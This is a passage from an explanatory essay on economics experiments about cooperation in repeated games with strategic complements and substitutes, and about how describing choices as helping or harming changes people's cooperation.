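| **Rounds 1–15** | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| **Rounds 16–30** | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| **Last round** | −0.26 | 0.12 |
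| **Pairs that settled on full cooperation, all rounds** | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| **Other pairs, all rounds** | −0.08 | 0.20 |

Eleven pairs under each condition settled on full cooperation and kept to it until the last few rounds. They took 14 rounds on average to reach it under substitutes and 7 under complements. After that, pairs in the two conditions behaved alike. Most of the overall difference between the conditions came from the pairs that never settled on full cooperation.

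Potters and Suetens explain this by a mixture of people. Suppose one player cooperates fully and the other best-responds. With a positive externality, the first chooses 25.5. The second partly follows and chooses 17.4 if strategies are complements, but chooses 10.6 if they are substitutes. The pair scores 0.65 on the cooperation scale with complements and 0.35 with substitutes, although the players' motives are the same in both cases.

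Potters and Suetens reached the same conclusions when they measured cooperation by what the players earned, so the result is apparently not just a product of the measure used. However, that same pair earns less under complements, averaging about 33 points instead of 35.

When one player became more cooperative, the partner tended to follow, even under substitutes, where the best response is to become less cooperative. Players therefore weren't simply best-responding. The tendency to follow was stronger under complements, and among pairs that never reached full cooperation, it was clear only under complements.

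Heller and Winter cite this experiment to support their theory of biased beliefs, which predicts that efficient outcomes are easier to sustain with complements. The mixture of cooperators and best-responders can explain the result without biased beliefs.

Potters and Suetens (2020), in *Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity*, tested whether a steeper slope has a larger effect. Their 74 participants in Copenhagen again played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. All the games had strategic complements, the same equilibrium and the same joint-payoff maximum. Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.6 increased cooperation.

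In another version the slope stayed at 0.2, but mistakes reduced a player's payoff by more. A player who exploited a cooperative partner could now earn 209.5 instead of 140.4, and the exploited partner lost 37.7 instead of earning 59.0. This change didn't reduce cooperation, although players best-responded more often. Only ten pairs played that version, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of exploitation decides whether people cooperate.

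### When nobody knows which round is the last

That idea became central when the same games were played without a fixed end. *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2016) used the two games with positive externalities. After every round, there was a 90% chance of another with the same partner. When a match ended, players started another with a new partner. Each of the 160 students played at least 20 matches, which lasted ten rounds on average.

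A continuation chance of 0.9 works like a discount factor of 0.9, well above the 0.56 needed for full cooperation in both games. But that threshold assumes both players trust each other to follow the plan, and it doesn't depend on the payoff to a player who cooperates while the partner doesn't.

Mermer and colleagues reduce each game to two choices, full cooperation and the best response to it, which they treat as defection. Both reduced games are prisoner's dilemmas.

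| Player's payoff | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| **Only the partner cooperates** | 60.14 | 60.14 |
| **Only the player cooperates** | 5.89 | 10.71 |
| **Both defect** | 34.90 | 18.17 |

Cooperating alone is worse under complements than under substitutes, and mutual defection is much less bad. Defectors choose 17.4 under complements, which is still above the equilibrium of 14. Under substitutes they choose 10.6, and two defectors do each other real damage. Players therefore have more to lose and less to gain from trying to cooperate under complements.

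Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a stricter threshold that reflects this risk. If $a$ is the payoff from cooperating alone, $b$ from defecting alone, $c$ from mutual cooperation and $d$ from mutual defection, it is

$$\delta^* = \frac{b - c + d - a}{b - a}.$$

This is 0.870 for complements and 0.518 for substitutes. One can read it as the discount factor at which a player is indifferent between cooperating until the partner defects and always defecting, when the partner is equally likely to follow either plan.

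By the same calculation, at a continuation chance of 0.9, a player should start by cooperating under complements only if the partner is at least 39% likely to do the same, while under substitutes a 4% chance is enough.

These figures depend on reducing the game to two choices. If defection instead means the equilibrium choice of 14, Mermer and colleagues get thresholds of 0.783 and 0.664, which are in the same order but much closer together. The 0.518 threshold is below the 0.56 from the full game because the two-choice version replaces the equilibrium payoff of 27.71 with a lower payoff of 18.17.

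The students' behaviour fits the order. By the end of the experiment, about 25% of students began a new match with full cooperation under substitutes, compared with about 5% under complements. Over all rounds of the last ten matches, about 40% of choices were fully cooperative under substitutes and about 25% under complements.

But average choices hardly differed, at 19.09 under substitutes and 18.70 under complements. Among choices that weren't fully cooperative, the average was somewhat higher under complements (17.59 against 16.65), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Players again followed each other more under complements. With fully cooperative choices excluded, when one player raised their choice by 1, the other's next choice rose by about 0.78 under complements, compared with 0.58 under substitutes.

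The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), puts more emphasis on how matches begin. The working paper's main result was that average choices didn't differ between complements and substitutes. The article emphasizes that first rounds were significantly more cooperative under substitutes, then reports that this difference disappears as a match goes on because players follow cooperative partners more readily under complements. The two accounts are compatible, and both attribute the early difference to risk.

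Complements seem to make cooperation harder to start but easier to spread. This could reconcile the two experiments. In the earlier one, players had 30 rounds with the same partner, and so more time to follow each other. They also played only one match, whereas the students in the later experiment played 20 and could learn how often a cooperative opening failed. But the experiments differ in several ways, and neither isolates the effect of a fixed end.

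### Doing good or avoiding harm

Neither experiment's instructions described a choice as kind or harmful. James Andreoni suspected that such descriptions matter. His *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994) compared two versions of the linear public-good game with identical incentives.

In the game with four players and 20 units each, for example, players are usually told that each unit they give to the common fund pays 0.4 to everyone. Experimenters could instead tell them that they each start with 32, and that each unit they keep adds 0.6 to their own earnings and takes 0.4 from each of the others. Someone who keeps 5 units earns the same either way, but the first wording presents the choice as whether to help the others, and the second as whether to harm them.

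People cooperated much less under the negative wording. *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1995) interprets this as an asymmetry between the warm glow of doing good and the "cold-prickle" of doing something bad. If people enjoy helping more than they dislike harming, that might partly explain why they cooperate more in public-good experiments than in experiments on shared resources and competing firms.

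A follow-up with nearly the same title, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, also found a difference overall. The negative wording had the strongest effect on people who mainly valued their own earnings and no significant effect on those who valued cooperation.

Potters and Suetens list several other studies that found more cooperation with positive externalities, including Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of public-good experiments. They also cite an exception from 1986, in which Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer found that people left more in a shared resource than they gave to an equivalent public good. Some later comparisons of giving and taking found more cooperation when people give, some found more when they take, and some found no difference.

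More recent work found an effect in the same direction as Andreoni's for one kind of problem. Five laboratory and online experiments with 2,584 participants compared providing a new public good with maintaining an existing one. The incentives were the same, but more people free-rode in the maintenance version, and fewer were willing to cooperate if others did. The version also affected how kind participants judged the same cooperation by others to be. Some participants misunderstood the game, and their misunderstandings depended on the version, but the difference in willingness to cooperate remained after accounting for this.

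The opposite happens when one person decides how to divide money with another. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 decisions and found that people were more generous when they could take money from the other person than when they could give it. This may be because leaving someone's money alone feels like the normal thing to do. The result can't be applied directly to public goods, because the recipient makes no choice and so nobody has to worry about whether others will cooperate.

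The sign of the externality made no difference in Potters and Suetens's experiment, probably because the positive and negative versions were the same game with the numbers reversed. The instructions did not draw attention to the direction of the externality, so a player who looked only at payoffs had no reason to treat the versions differently. Andreoni also kept the payoffs the same, but told people whether they were benefiting or harming others.

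The players' motives may have differed too. Most pairs that had cooperated fully stopped doing so just before the end, which Potters and Suetens take as a sign that their cooperation was largely strategic. Players who cooperate to keep a profitable partnership going have less need of a warm glow, so the wording might have had little effect on them even if the instructions had described choices in terms of help and harm. Neither experiment combined long partnerships with such wording.
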